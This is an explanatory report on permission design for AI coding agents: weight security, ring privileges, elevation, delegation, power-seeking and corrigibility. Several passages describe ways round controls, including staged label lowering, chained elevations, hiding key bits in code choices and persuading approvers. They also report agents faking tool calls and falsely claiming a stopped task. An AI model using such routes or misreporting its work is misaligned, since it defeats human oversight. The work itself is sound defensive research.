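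All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions, and OpenAI was reportedly still putting its guidelines into effect. Independent checks cover much less. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the accidental grading, but that is only one problem. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, had published a review of OpenAI's July incident, while Anthropic was only planning one. A review of an incident can establish what went wrong without testing whether the new training controls work. OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify a safety case, which would be a more direct check.

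Government has not yet filled the gap. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge during development itself, but the institute wants to help establish best practice rather than impose requirements.

### Security levels for model weights

The best-known scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by RAND, a US research organisation. It has five levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a developer's defences should withstand.

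| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions, in their top-priority operations |

An agent with an account on the company's network is in much the same position as an insider, so SL3 is a natural minimum wherever agents work near the weights. A model with strong hacking skills may require a higher level.

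The scale measures resistance to theft, and protection against theft does not always protect against modification. When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte checkpoint would take more than eleven days to copy out, which gives staff time to notice. The limit does not prevent an attacker from overwriting the checkpoint, because overwriting sends no data out. Protection against modification requires the other measures in the pipeline. The training job may create new checkpoints but not replace old ones, and the serving system checks a file's signature before loading it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists sabotage and manipulation of its models, as well as theft, as things to prevent.

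In their recent posts, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI rates its defences on RAND's scale. Anthropic reports that it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and OpenAI reports that it has reduced standing privileges in its research environment. Neither says how many accounts still have such access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it. This is the right time to apply them, because a model can damage a training pipeline before release.

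### When models write most of the changes

Each approval in the pipeline depends on a reviewer having time to read the change. If agents write most of the code and the training environments, they can produce changes faster than people can read them, as Anthropic found with its environments. Anthropic's response includes automatically reviewing changes to infrastructure code before they merge.

Automated review still leaves people to separate harmful changes from false alarms, which is difficult when most changes are harmless. Suppose agents propose 2,000 changes a week and 1% of them are harmful. A reviewing model with the error rates that Wang, Zhang and Shao measured on planted tampering would flag about 15 of the 20 harmful changes and miss the other five. It would also flag about 125 of the 1,980 harmless ones. About one flag in nine would be correct, and a person who had seen eight false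 alarms in a row might well dismiss the next flag even if it were correct.

Path rules can reduce the review load before any model judges a change. If only 40 of the 2,000 changes touch the grader, the training data or the code that writes checkpoints, two people can read all 40, whether or not the automated reviewer flags them. The influence graph identifies those 40 if it includes the files that the grader, training data and checkpoint code depend on.

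OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A model used as a reviewer then becomes part of the pipeline it protects. If a flawed grader has taught one model to cheat, a reviewer trained with the same grader may have learned to overlook the same cheating. A team can reduce this risk by using a reviewer from another developer, or a checkpoint from before the grader was used in training, and by storing that reviewer where the coding agent has no permission to retrain or replace it.

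## Granting, raising and delegating permissions

Most of the rules so far keep an agent's permissions fixed or let them shrink, but some jobs need more authority partway through. Suppose the date bug has already put wrong dates into the company's production database. To finish the job, the coding agent has to run a script that irreversibly overwrites them. Its ring 2 permissions don't cover this, so either the developer runs the script herself or the system temporarily gives the agent more authority. The rules for raising permissions matter as much as the permissions themselves, because an agent that can get any permission by asking has no real limits.

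### System Z and tranquility

McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, made this point with an imaginary system called System Z. Bell and LaPadula had defined a secure system as one in which every state obeys their rules on reading and writing. System Z starts in such a state and has only one kind of action:

1. A subject asks for any kind of access to any object.
2. The system moves every subject and object to the lowest secrecy level.
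3. It records the permission and grants the access.

When everything is at one level, no subject can read up or write down, so every state meets the definition even though any subject can access any object.

The same trick works with rings. The coding agent in ring 2 cannot write to the grader in ring 1. If the system first moves everything to ring 3, the test becomes 3 ≤ 3 and the agent can overwrite the grader. Someone who checked the labels at any single moment would find no violation.

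Bell and LaPadula's "Basic Security Theorem" states, roughly, that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and no step introduces or keeps an access that breaks the rules. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* proves the same theorem with the rule on writing reversed, so that subjects can copy secrets into public files. The theorem holds for almost any definition of a secure state, so it is not evidence that a particular definition is good.

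McLean concluded that a definition of security must also cover the steps between states. In his version, one action may grant an access or change a label, but not both, and a new access must be allowed under the current labels. This excludes System Z, but apparently not a slower version that lowers the labels in one action and grants the access in the next, because his conditions on label changes don't restrict who may make them.

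Tranquility restricts changes to the labels of subjects and objects while they are in use. Strong tranquility forbids any change during normal operation, while weak tranquility allows changes that do not violate the policy. Some of McLean's critics argued that Bell and LaPadula's model implicitly included tranquility. He replied that one of the model's rules for Multics violates it, and that a model without exceptions would be too restrictive to be practical. For agents, strong tranquility would rule out both temporary elevation and the low-water mark.

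A workable weak form lets an agent move to a higher-numbered ring at any time, as in Multics. Moving an agent to a lower-numbered ring, or an object to a higher-numbered one, lets the agent write to more objects, so something outside the agent's control has to decide whether to allow it.

When an agent loses rights, the system must withdraw any access the agent already has. Otherwise, a program the agent started in ring 1 could keep running after the agent returns to ring 2. Li and colleagues found that stopping background tasks was unreliable in two of the three coding agents they tested. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task and removed it from the list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping background tasks. Codex CLI stopped its task cleanly. A supervisor outside the agent should therefore end these processes and confirm with the operating system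 that they are gone.

### Whether a right can ever leak

Checking each change separately does not show what access a series of changes could grant. If an agent may create files, start sub-agents and share anything it owns, the developer wants to know whether any sequence of these steps could give a sub-agent write access to the grader.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, called this the safety question. Their model represents permissions as a matrix of subjects and objects, which changes only through commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. An operation can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, one command lets a file's owner share it:

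if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *write* into (friend, file)

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, distinguish six versions of the question. The most relevant here is whether a particular subject can ever gain a particular right to a particular object.

The question is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every possible system. Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, outlines the proof, which uses a protection system to imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. In outline:

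1. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and a special right links it to the next.
2. Other rights record the symbol on each square, the machine's position and its current state.
3. Each command tests and changes these rights to carry out one step of the computation.
4. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.
5. The right in question appears only if the machine reaches its final state and halts.

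A program that could answer every safety question could therefore determine whether any computation ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

Safety becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. A command can then create a subject but cannot give it rights in the same step, so new subjects start out indistinguishable. Extra subjects therefore don't help to leak a right, which limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leaks one. Tripunitara and Li found and corrected an error in the original proof, which wrongly ignored deletions. Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems are not very realistic, since creating a file and becoming its owner already takes two operations. Other restrictions work better. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* notes that in the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system whose security a program can check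 in time proportional to the system's size.

A designer can choose rules for changing permissions that are simple enough to analyse, and so does not need a method that works for every system. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in grammars. No program can detect ambiguity in every grammar, but people can prove that a particular programming language's grammar is unambiguous.

The most useful restriction is on creating new kinds of subject and object. With a fixed list of both, a cautious check is short:

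1. Ignore every rule that removes a right.
2. Apply every rule that can add a right, assuming that people approve every request.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

With 3 rights, 10 subjects and 200 objects, the check can add at most 6,000 rights before it stops. Ignoring removals can overstate what a subject might gain but never understate it, because the rules test only whether rights are present. If the agent's row does not include write access to the grader when the check ends, no permitted sequence of steps can add it. The same check works for sub-agents if each kind has one row that covers every copy. If a right appears only when the check assumes approval, only a person's refusal prevents the subject from gaining that right.

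### Trust scores and temporary elevation

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which uses the four rings described earlier, can raise an agent's ring permanently or for a limited time. Microsoft's draft specification bases both on a trust score from 0 to 1.

| Ring | Standing access | Temporary elevation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score above 0.95, and consensus | Score of at least 0.85, and a sponsor's attestation |
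| 2 | Score above 0.60 | Score of at least 0.50 |
| 3 | Default | Not applicable |

An elevation lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most. If the coding agent has a score of 0.88, its standing ring is 2. To run the database script, it asks for ring 1 and gives a reason, and a sponsor vouches for it. The system grants the request because 0.88 is above the 0.85 threshold, and the agent returns to ring 2 when the elevation expires.

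The time limit restricts the agent less than it seems to. Ring 1 allows 50 requests a second, so an agent can make about 15,000 requests in five minutes and 180,000 in an hour. The agent asked for elevation to run one script, but it gets everything ring 1 allows, including unrestricted file access. The specification bars an agent from holding two elevations at once in a session, but its listed reasons for refusing a request don't include a limit on consecutive elevations. An agent with a cooperative sponsor could therefore stay in ring 1 almost continuously without meeting the 0.95 threshold. The list also covers a missing attestation but not a false one, so a team should require the sponsor's digital signature.

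The score is harder to justify than the time limit. It summarises past behaviour, and a clean record rules out only fairly high failure rates. If an agent has completed n similar, independent tasks without a violation, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean tasks, the true rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the agent would need about 30,000 clean tasks.

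Even that many tasks would not establish how the agent will behave with more access, because the estimate applies only to tasks like the earlier ones. The agent earned its score in ring 2, where it could not damage the production database. A planning agent may also understand that good behaviour brings more access. Until its first elevation, an agent that is reliable everywhere and one that behaves well only to gain access could have identical records. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent can do routine work without mistakes, but weak evidence about what it will do with new powers.

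A low score is more useful, because an agent that has misused ring 2 should not get ring 1. The specification recommends demoting an agent when its score falls below the threshold for its ring. It also describes a quarantine for misbehaving agents, but states that the reference software does not yet enforce the restrictions. A team should reset the score whenever the agent's configuration fingerprint changes.

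### Human approval and model-based reviewers

Requiring a person to approve each elevation seems safer than relying on a score, but people get used to saying yes. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. It would be alarming if users approved harmful requests at the same rate. An agent that asked twice for the same harmful permission would then succeed at least once with probability

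1 − 0.07² ≈ 99.5%

if the two decisions were independent. The system should therefore remember refusals and show them when the agent asks again.

The approver also needs accurate information. If the agent writes the explanation of its own request, an injected instruction can influence it. "Correct the date format in old orders" could describe a safe script or one that also deletes customer records. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation from facts held by the system that grants the permission, such as the task, the exact permissions and the kinds of data the session has accessed. For the database script, the developer should see the script, the tables it changes, the number of rows affected in a trial run on a copy, and a warning that the agent has read an outside web page. Her approval should apply only to that version of the script.

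Some products use the model-based reviewers described earlier to ask a person less often. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the only wrong refusal came from Claude Code's monitor, which classified an action on a harmless test file as "irreversible local destruction". The refusal message also gave the agent the option of trying another tool. This helps when the refusal is a mistake, but it encourages the agent to look for a way around a correct one.

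Claude Code's monitor refused one of the 15 harmless actions that reached it, which is consistent with a true refusal rate of about 1% to 30%. At 200 harmless actions a day, that would mean two to 60 wrong refusals. Neither these tests nor the 93% figure measures how often a reviewer approves a harmful action, which matters more.

Until a team has measured that rate on its own harmful test cases, it should let a model-based reviewer refuse requests or pass them to a person, but not approve anything beyond fixed limits. For example, the reviewer could approve an extra folder for the date fix but could not grant access to the grader. This would limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

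### Delegating to sub-agents

An agent can also pass on permissions it already has. A sub-agent's authority should be no greater than its parent's and usually much smaller. If A is the set of actions an agent may cause and T is the time its authority expires, delegation should satisfy

A(child) ⊆ A(parent) and T(child) ≤ T(parent)

When every delegation follows these rules, no agent in a chain has more authority than the first. Surapani and colleagues extend the chain so that it starts with the human user, passes through the company that runs the system, and then reaches the main agent, its sub-agents and their tools. The company's policy can still forbid something the user asks for.

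Current coding agents meet only the minimum requirement, that a sub-agent gets no more access than its parent. The sub-agents that Li and colleagues tested had the same access outside the workspace as their parents in 45 of 45 runs. A sub-agent that only needs to read a web page about date formats would therefore start with the same write access as the main agent.

The Agent Governance Toolkit requires that a child's ring be no more privileged than its parent's effective ring, which includes any temporary elevation. An agent elevated to ring 1 for five minutes could therefore create a ring 1 child in the last second. The rule applies at delegation, so the team must also ensure that the child loses ring 1 when the parent does.

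Capability tokens can enforce narrower delegation without asking a central server to approve every hand-over. In one design, known as a macaroon, the issuer signs a grant using a secret key K, and each holder can add restrictions:

t₀ = HMAC(K, "write to the repository until 15:00")
t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "only the date module")

HMAC produces a short code that nobody can reverse to recover the key. The agent gives its sub-agent both descriptions and t₁, but not t₀. When the sub-agent asks to write, the file service recomputes the codes from K and checks that both restrictions allow the request. The sub-agent can add a third restriction, but it cannot remove the second because it does not know t₀.

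If a parent agent and its sub-agent run under the same user account, the sub-agent may be able to read the parent's token from memory or the environment. Tokens also do not stop a read-only sub-agent from passing an instruction injected into a page to a parent that has write access.

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes a related arrangement called a task lease. An agent has almost no authority until it receives a task. The lease lists the agent's permissions, budget and expiry time. It ends when the task finishes, the time or budget runs out, or the agent stops sending its regular signal. The agent can pass on only a narrower version of its lease. Zhu also separates permission to use files and tools from the privilege of approving changes or granting access to others. This makes leaks easier to analyse, because an agent that can write to a file does not automatically get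 the right to share it. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, but makes no general claim about performance.

Delegating narrow permissions to each sub-agent does not limit what several sub-agents can do together. If one can read customer records and another can post to a public site, together they could expose those records. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

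### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues address combinations with a proposal called elastic least privilege. Each agent has three boundaries:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions it always has.
- The envelope is the largest set its owner will allow without a change of policy.
- The ceiling forbids certain permissions outright and certain combinations within one session.

The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. Between the baseline and the ceiling, the agent can borrow permissions for a limited time, and each one uses up a budget that refills slowly. The cost per minute is

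cost = Σ hᵢwᵢ / (1 − φ)

Here wᵢ is the power of each borrowed permission (for example, 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration), and hᵢ rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. φ is the fraction of the three properties in the forbidden combination that the session has. Suppose an agent has read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input. Borrowing read access to the code uses 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units of budget a minute. Adding write access to a public repository gives the session two of the three properties, so the two permissions together use (1 + 3) / (1 − 2/3) = 12 units a minute. The system refuses the third property regardless of the budget.

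Parkinson and colleagues simulated an agent fixing a failing build. The agent borrowed read access first, then write access for six minutes, and returned both when it finished. This cost 93 units in total, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

They also simulated an agent that followed an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrowed access to eight private repositories, but the remaining budget could not cover a ninth. The system combined that request and 21 later ones into one question for the owner. When the budget ran out, the agent lost all eight permissions. Its attempts to publish failed before and after it lost them, because the session's record showed that it had read private data. These simulations are illustrations with chosen numbers, not tests of a working system.

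The budget gives a firm limit if every route to a resource goes through the system that issues permissions:

total power × time ≤ starting budget + refill + extra budget the owner approves

In the simulation, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so an agent can use at most 900 units in an hour without extra approval. That is enough to hold five write permissions for the whole hour, or fewer when the session is close to a forbidden combination. Sub-agents share their parent's budget and session record, so splitting the work among them does not raise the limit. Delays in withdrawing a permission can push total use slightly above the limit.

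The proposal also shows the agent the cost of each permission, to encourage it to choose lower-cost ones. Agents may need this encouragement. In a study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Nobody has yet shown that visible costs would change this. An agent might ignore them, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. An agent following injected instructions could also use high costs to find the most sensitive resources.

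| Method | What extra authority requires | What ends it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit elevation | A trust score and, for ring 1, a sponsor | Five minutes by default, an hour at most | Covers the whole ring, whatever the task |
| Capability token | A new grant from the issuer | The expiry time in the token | Another process may copy the token |
| Task lease | A new or revised lease for the task | End of the task, time or budget | Only small tests so far |
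| Elastic least privilege | Enough budget, within the envelope and ceiling | Expiry, early return or an empty budget | No test with real agents |

None of these time limits suits the database script, which could do all its damage in a few seconds. Parkinson and colleagues recommend either forbidding authority whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use. The team could let the agent write the script and test it on a copy of the database. After the developer approves that exact version, a separate program with the database credential would back up the database and run the script once, so the agent would never leave ring 2.

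## Which guarantees survive an agent that reasons about its permissions

An agent that understands its permissions may plan around them. Although access control methods date from an era of simpler programs, Anderson, Bell and LaPadula already had hostile users and Trojan horses in mind. The possibility of a scheming agent, meaning one that hides its aims while pursuing them, therefore does not show that mandatory access control fails.

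Some recent designs for agents drop this assumption. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires. This definition would cover an agent that edits the grader on its own initiative, but they also assume that only hostile input causes escalation, so they leave that case out.

An agent does differ from the hostile programs of the 1970s in ways that matter for the guarantees:

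- It needs real authority. A team can run a suspicious program with almost no rights, but a coding agent that cannot write source files is useless.
- It can search for gaps as it works, whereas a Trojan horse only carries out its author's plan.
- It can persuade people. It writes many of the requests and summaries on which they base their approvals.
- It may write the code that enforces the policy, for example when the team asks it to fix a bug in the harness.

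### When wider permissions are worth seeking

A small model shows when an agent would have a reason to use these advantages. Suppose the coding agent chooses whatever gives the highest expected score. An extra permission would raise its score by g. With probability p, someone detects the attempt, which costs the agent L. It seeks the permission when

g > p × L

If an agent gains g = 0.5 from a permission and faces a penalty of L = 3 with probability p, it seeks the permission at p = 0.1, because the expected penalty of 0.3 is less than the gain. At p = 0.2 the expected penalty is 0.6, so it does not. The agent's decision changes at p = g / L, or about 17%.

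The deterrent effect of a penalty depends on p, the agent's own estimate of the probability of detection on the least detectable route. If nine routes to the grader each carry a 20% risk of detection and another carries 10%, the agent takes the 10% route. Penalties also work only if the agent has something to lose, and it may not near the end of its last task.

An agent that weighs gains against losses will attempt a forbidden change if q × g > p × L, where q is the chance that the attempt succeeds, g is the gain from success, p is the chance of being caught, and L is the loss if caught. A complete block makes q zero, so the condition fails and the team does not need to know g or L, which nobody can currently measure for a language model.

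### Why many goals favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies when g is likely to be positive. It defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best score the agent can achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the expected value of the best of n outcomes is n / (n + 1).

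Suppose ring 2 lets the agent bring about three final outcomes and ring 1 adds nine more. The expected value of the best available outcome rises from 0.75 to about 0.92. For three-quarters of these random goals, the best of the twelve outcomes is one of the nine new ones, so ring 1 is worth having.

Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options available after another, most reward functions favour the larger set. This often applies when an agent can be shut down, because shutdown leaves it with a single outcome.

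The theorem concerns optimal behaviour, and developers do not choose goals at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that such theorems assume particular decision situations and a particular kind of goal, namely a discounted sum of rewards over time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost, and that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

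Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step. An agent may not pursue power even if it would help achieve its goals, because its other goals may count against doing so. Thorstad, for example, would not rob a bank, though money would help him with many of his aims. Anyone predicting catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. He doubts that language models would misread their goals so badly. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

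An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a model does during a task, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But his objection matters less here mainly because permission design depends on a much weaker claim than the one he disputes. It requires only that an agent can find an extra permission useful for its current task, for example when editing the test file is the quickest way to make the tests pass.

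### Agents that can change their own goals

Access to the grader is a special case because it lets an agent change what counts as success. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that an agent can program to alter its own observations. An agent that seeks reward sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it does this at the latest when

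P(box exists) > 1 / (2 − r)

The threshold is about 91% when r = 0.9 and 67% when r = 0.5, so by this bound an agent that is doing poorly at its real work needs less evidence before it switches.

Agents that seek a goal or correct predictions also use the box. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau consider, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids relying on it, because it can learn nothing about the outside world from a program it wrote itself. They present most of these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and the agents are idealised learners that no real computer could run.

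Self-modification does not always increase an agent's power. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduces the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent a very high reward for making itself unable to act further. An agent that maximises utility accepts, and does very badly if the offer is false (Alignment Forum, *Simpleton Gambit*).

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose a chess-playing agent discovers a command that sets its score to the maximum permanently:

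- An agent that judges the future by whatever goal it will have then uses the command.
- An agent that judges by its present goal, but ignores how the change would affect its later moves, is indifferent. It may use the command by accident.
- An agent that judges by its present goal and foresees the effect leaves the command alone, because its future self would stop trying to win.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent will not change its goal if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues extended this result to agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. Their proof covers the agent's goal but not the data it receives, so a chess-playing agent might still alter the program that reports the result of its game. An agent that protects its goal also resists its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in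 it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) looks for designs that avoid both problems. In its example, an agent moves objects on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on switches that change what earns a reward.

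| Design | How it scores a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the reward it will actually receive | Uses the switches so that both objects pay, then gathers both |
| Current reward, foresees changes | By today's reward function, knowing that a new one would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks |
| Current reward, ignores changes | By today's reward function, as if it will always apply | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and ends up gathering diamonds |
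| Direct learning | By its best estimate of what the user wants | Goes to the user first, if it knows the correction is reliable, then gathers diamonds |

The results for the two current-reward designs require that the reward function affects only the agent's choices and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. They can fail if, for example, other people can see the agent's goal, because the agent might then change its goal to win their trust. A separate risk of direct learning is that the agent might interrogate the user forcefully to learn their preferences.

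Under the same study's definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event only if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. The designs in the table try to remove the reward for tampering with the grader, while a rule that denies every write to the grader removes the agent's ability to tamper with it directly. If no chain of influence leads from the agent's actions to the grader, tampering cannot be an instrumental goal, whatever the agent's design. However, the chain can run through people, such as a developer whom the agent can persuade to edit the grader.

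These models describe agents that maximise reward while they act. A deployed coding agent usually has fixed weights, and it may behave in ways learned in training that don't fit any simple goal. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying which paths to remove than for predicting how a particular model will behave.

### Corrigibility: accepting the loss of a permission

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite the usual incentives to resist. Such an agent lets people change it or turn it off, does not deceive them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and creates only successors that are also corrigible. A corrigible coding agent would give up a permission when asked and report any gap it found in the policy.

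They study a shutdown button, but the same calculation applies to a switch that revokes a permission. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and losing the permission is worth c. The developer will revoke it with probability 0.5. By misleading her, at a cost of 1 if it keeps the permission, the agent can reduce the probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Its expected scores are:

- Leave her alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c
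- Prevent revocation: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- Provoke revocation: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c

The agent does best by preventing revocation if c is below 7.75 and by provoking it if c is above 10.25. It leaves her alone only when c is between those values. If the agent loses nothing by misleading her, the only safe value is 10. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist in general. Setting c equal to the value of continuing removes both incentives in this example, but an agent that is indifferent to revocation also has no reason to repair a broken switch. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

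They also argue that penalties for deception do not solve the problem, because the agent then looks for kinds of deception they do not cover. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, makes a similar point about threats. If a person is ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of misbehaviour, the AI has a reason to gain control of the detonator or the person. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggests giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it turns itself off if it escapes control. Such an AI might instead manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this manageable, but it would be a serious problem if the agent could provoke a shutdown by damaging a production database.

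### The effect of search

A rule protects the grader from a planning agent only if it covers every route. Suppose 1,000 paths lead to protected objects, through tools, build steps, caches and services, and each has a 0.001 chance of being unprotected. If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An agent that tries one path by mistake gets through 0.1% of the time, compared with 63% for an agent that can try every path.

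Real paths are not independent. If all 1,000 depend on a single kernel check, the chance that any is open falls to 0.001, but if one is open, they all are. If flaws never occur together, exactly one path is open at any time. The expected number of open paths is one in every case. Since a searching agent needs only one gap, a shared check is usually safer, which supports Anderson's preference for one small mechanism.

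Adding a second, independent check to each path reduces 63% to about 0.1%. The gain is much smaller if the same people write both checks from the same list of files, because neither check protects a file missing from the list.

Alarms help too. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of stopping the agent for good. The chance that it finds an open path first is about

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

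Stopping an agent after failed attempts works only if it hasn't passed what it learned to other agents. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, according to an investigation that Gertler and colleagues cite, agents taught one another techniques for faking tool calls, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained small fakes. A team should therefore count failed attempts across all its agents and remove shared notes when it stops an agent.

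### Whether to hide the policy

Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 for open design, the principle that protection should depend on secrets that are easy to change, such as keys, and not on an attacker's ignorance of how the mechanism works. An agent that can read the whole policy can look for gaps without triggering alarms through failed attempts, which is a reason to hide it. But openness lets more people find mistakes, and an agent can reconstruct much of a hidden policy from refusals.

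Hiding the rules also makes alarms harder to interpret. An attempt to write to the grader may be innocent if nobody has told the agent that the grader is off limits, but it is better evidence of a problem if the harness gave the agent a clear rule against it.

A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent what it may do, what it may not do and how to ask for more access. It does not need other agents' permissions, the influence graph or a list of known weaknesses, so the principle of least privilege is a reason to withhold them. The controls should still hold if this information leaks.

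Keys, hidden tests and the choice of sessions to audit should stay secret. In the incentive model, fully auditing 10% of sessions does not deter the agent, while auditing 20% does if every audit detects misconduct. If the agent can predict which sessions people will audit, it faces no risk in the others. The team can therefore announce the audit rate but should choose the sessions at random, outside the agent's reach.

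### What a proof can cover

Some guarantees hold whatever the subject intends. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined one in 1982, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second sees. Let α be any sequence of actions by everyone on the system, and let purge(α) be the same sequence without the agent's actions. The agent does not interfere with ring 1 if

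what ring 1 sees after α = what ring 1 sees after purge(α), for every α

For example, suppose the agent edits a scratch file and tries to overwrite the grader, and then the training job reads the grader. The training job must read exactly the same contents as it would have if the agent had done nothing. The definition covers every possible sequence of actions, from random ones to the most cleverly planned.

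It is enough to prove two properties of single actions, without testing each sequence. No action by the agent may change anything visible to ring 1, and the effect of anyone else's action on ring 1's view must depend only on what ring 1 could already see. Proof also helps when an agent writes the enforcement code, because the team can require a formal proof with the code and check it with a small, trusted program. People still have to verify that the proof states the right property about an accurate model of the system, but they need not trust the agent that wrote the code.

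Full noninterference is too strict for most agent systems because the grading service has to read the agent's answers and reviewers have to read its proposals. A team can instead prove that the grader's file never changes unless the publishing procedure runs with two valid approvals.

That proof does not cover persuasion. Even under full noninterference, purging a sequence removes the agent's actions but leaves the developer's unchanged, when she might have approved a change only because the agent wrote a misleading summary. Although the system can verify that her approval is genuine, it has no way to check whether approving the change was wise.

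Permitted outputs cause a related difficulty, which Butler Lampson called the confinement problem in 1973. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without letting the program pass the data on. The program might hide information in a permitted output, such as the bill for its services. It might also use a covert channel, which is a channel not intended for communication, such as the load the program puts on the computer.

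A coding agent can leak a secret through arbitrary choices in the code it writes. If each bug fix leaves it 20 free two-way choices, such as which of two equivalent expressions to use, it can hide 20 bits in the fix. It could leak a 256-bit key in 13 correct fixes. Someone who decoded the key could make changes that the agent cannot. Code review would probably not reveal the leak, which is another reason to keep keys in a credential broker.

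### How far to rely on enforcement

Complete enforcement is nearly sufficient to protect the grader and the permission settings, which the coding agent never needs to change, but not the source file, which it does need to change. Even for the grader, complete enforcement is hard to achieve because it must cover the kernel, the hardware, the list of paths and the people who can change the files.

Others expect enforcement only to buy time. Soares and colleagues warn that a smarter-than-human agent might get around limits that seemed solid to their designers. They think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but lacks the ability. They would remove the incentive instead, as an engineer would redesign a toaster that burns bread rather than add a cooling element.

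This view is too pessimistic about the few properties that a team can prove, because a correct proof holds however intelligent the agent is. It is more convincing about the proof's assumptions, since a more capable agent may find a hardware flaw that the formal model omits or write a more persuasive request. Gaining time is also worthwhile if the team uses it to test the agent, repair gaps and improve training.

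A team probably needs both enforcement and an agent disposed to respect limits. Suppose an agent tries to exceed its permissions in 1% of sessions and enforcement fails against 2% of attempts. If the two are independent, 0.02% of sessions end in a breach. The true figure could be much higher, because the agents that try hardest may also be the best at finding gaps. An agent that helped write the enforcement code could also make both protections fail together.

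A team depends most on the agent's disposition for source code and approval requests, where the agent has legitimate authority and reviewers miss things. Nobody can yet verify a language model's disposition directly, so the team has to rely on evidence of how agents behave when a permission blocks their task.

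## What agents do when a permission blocks their task

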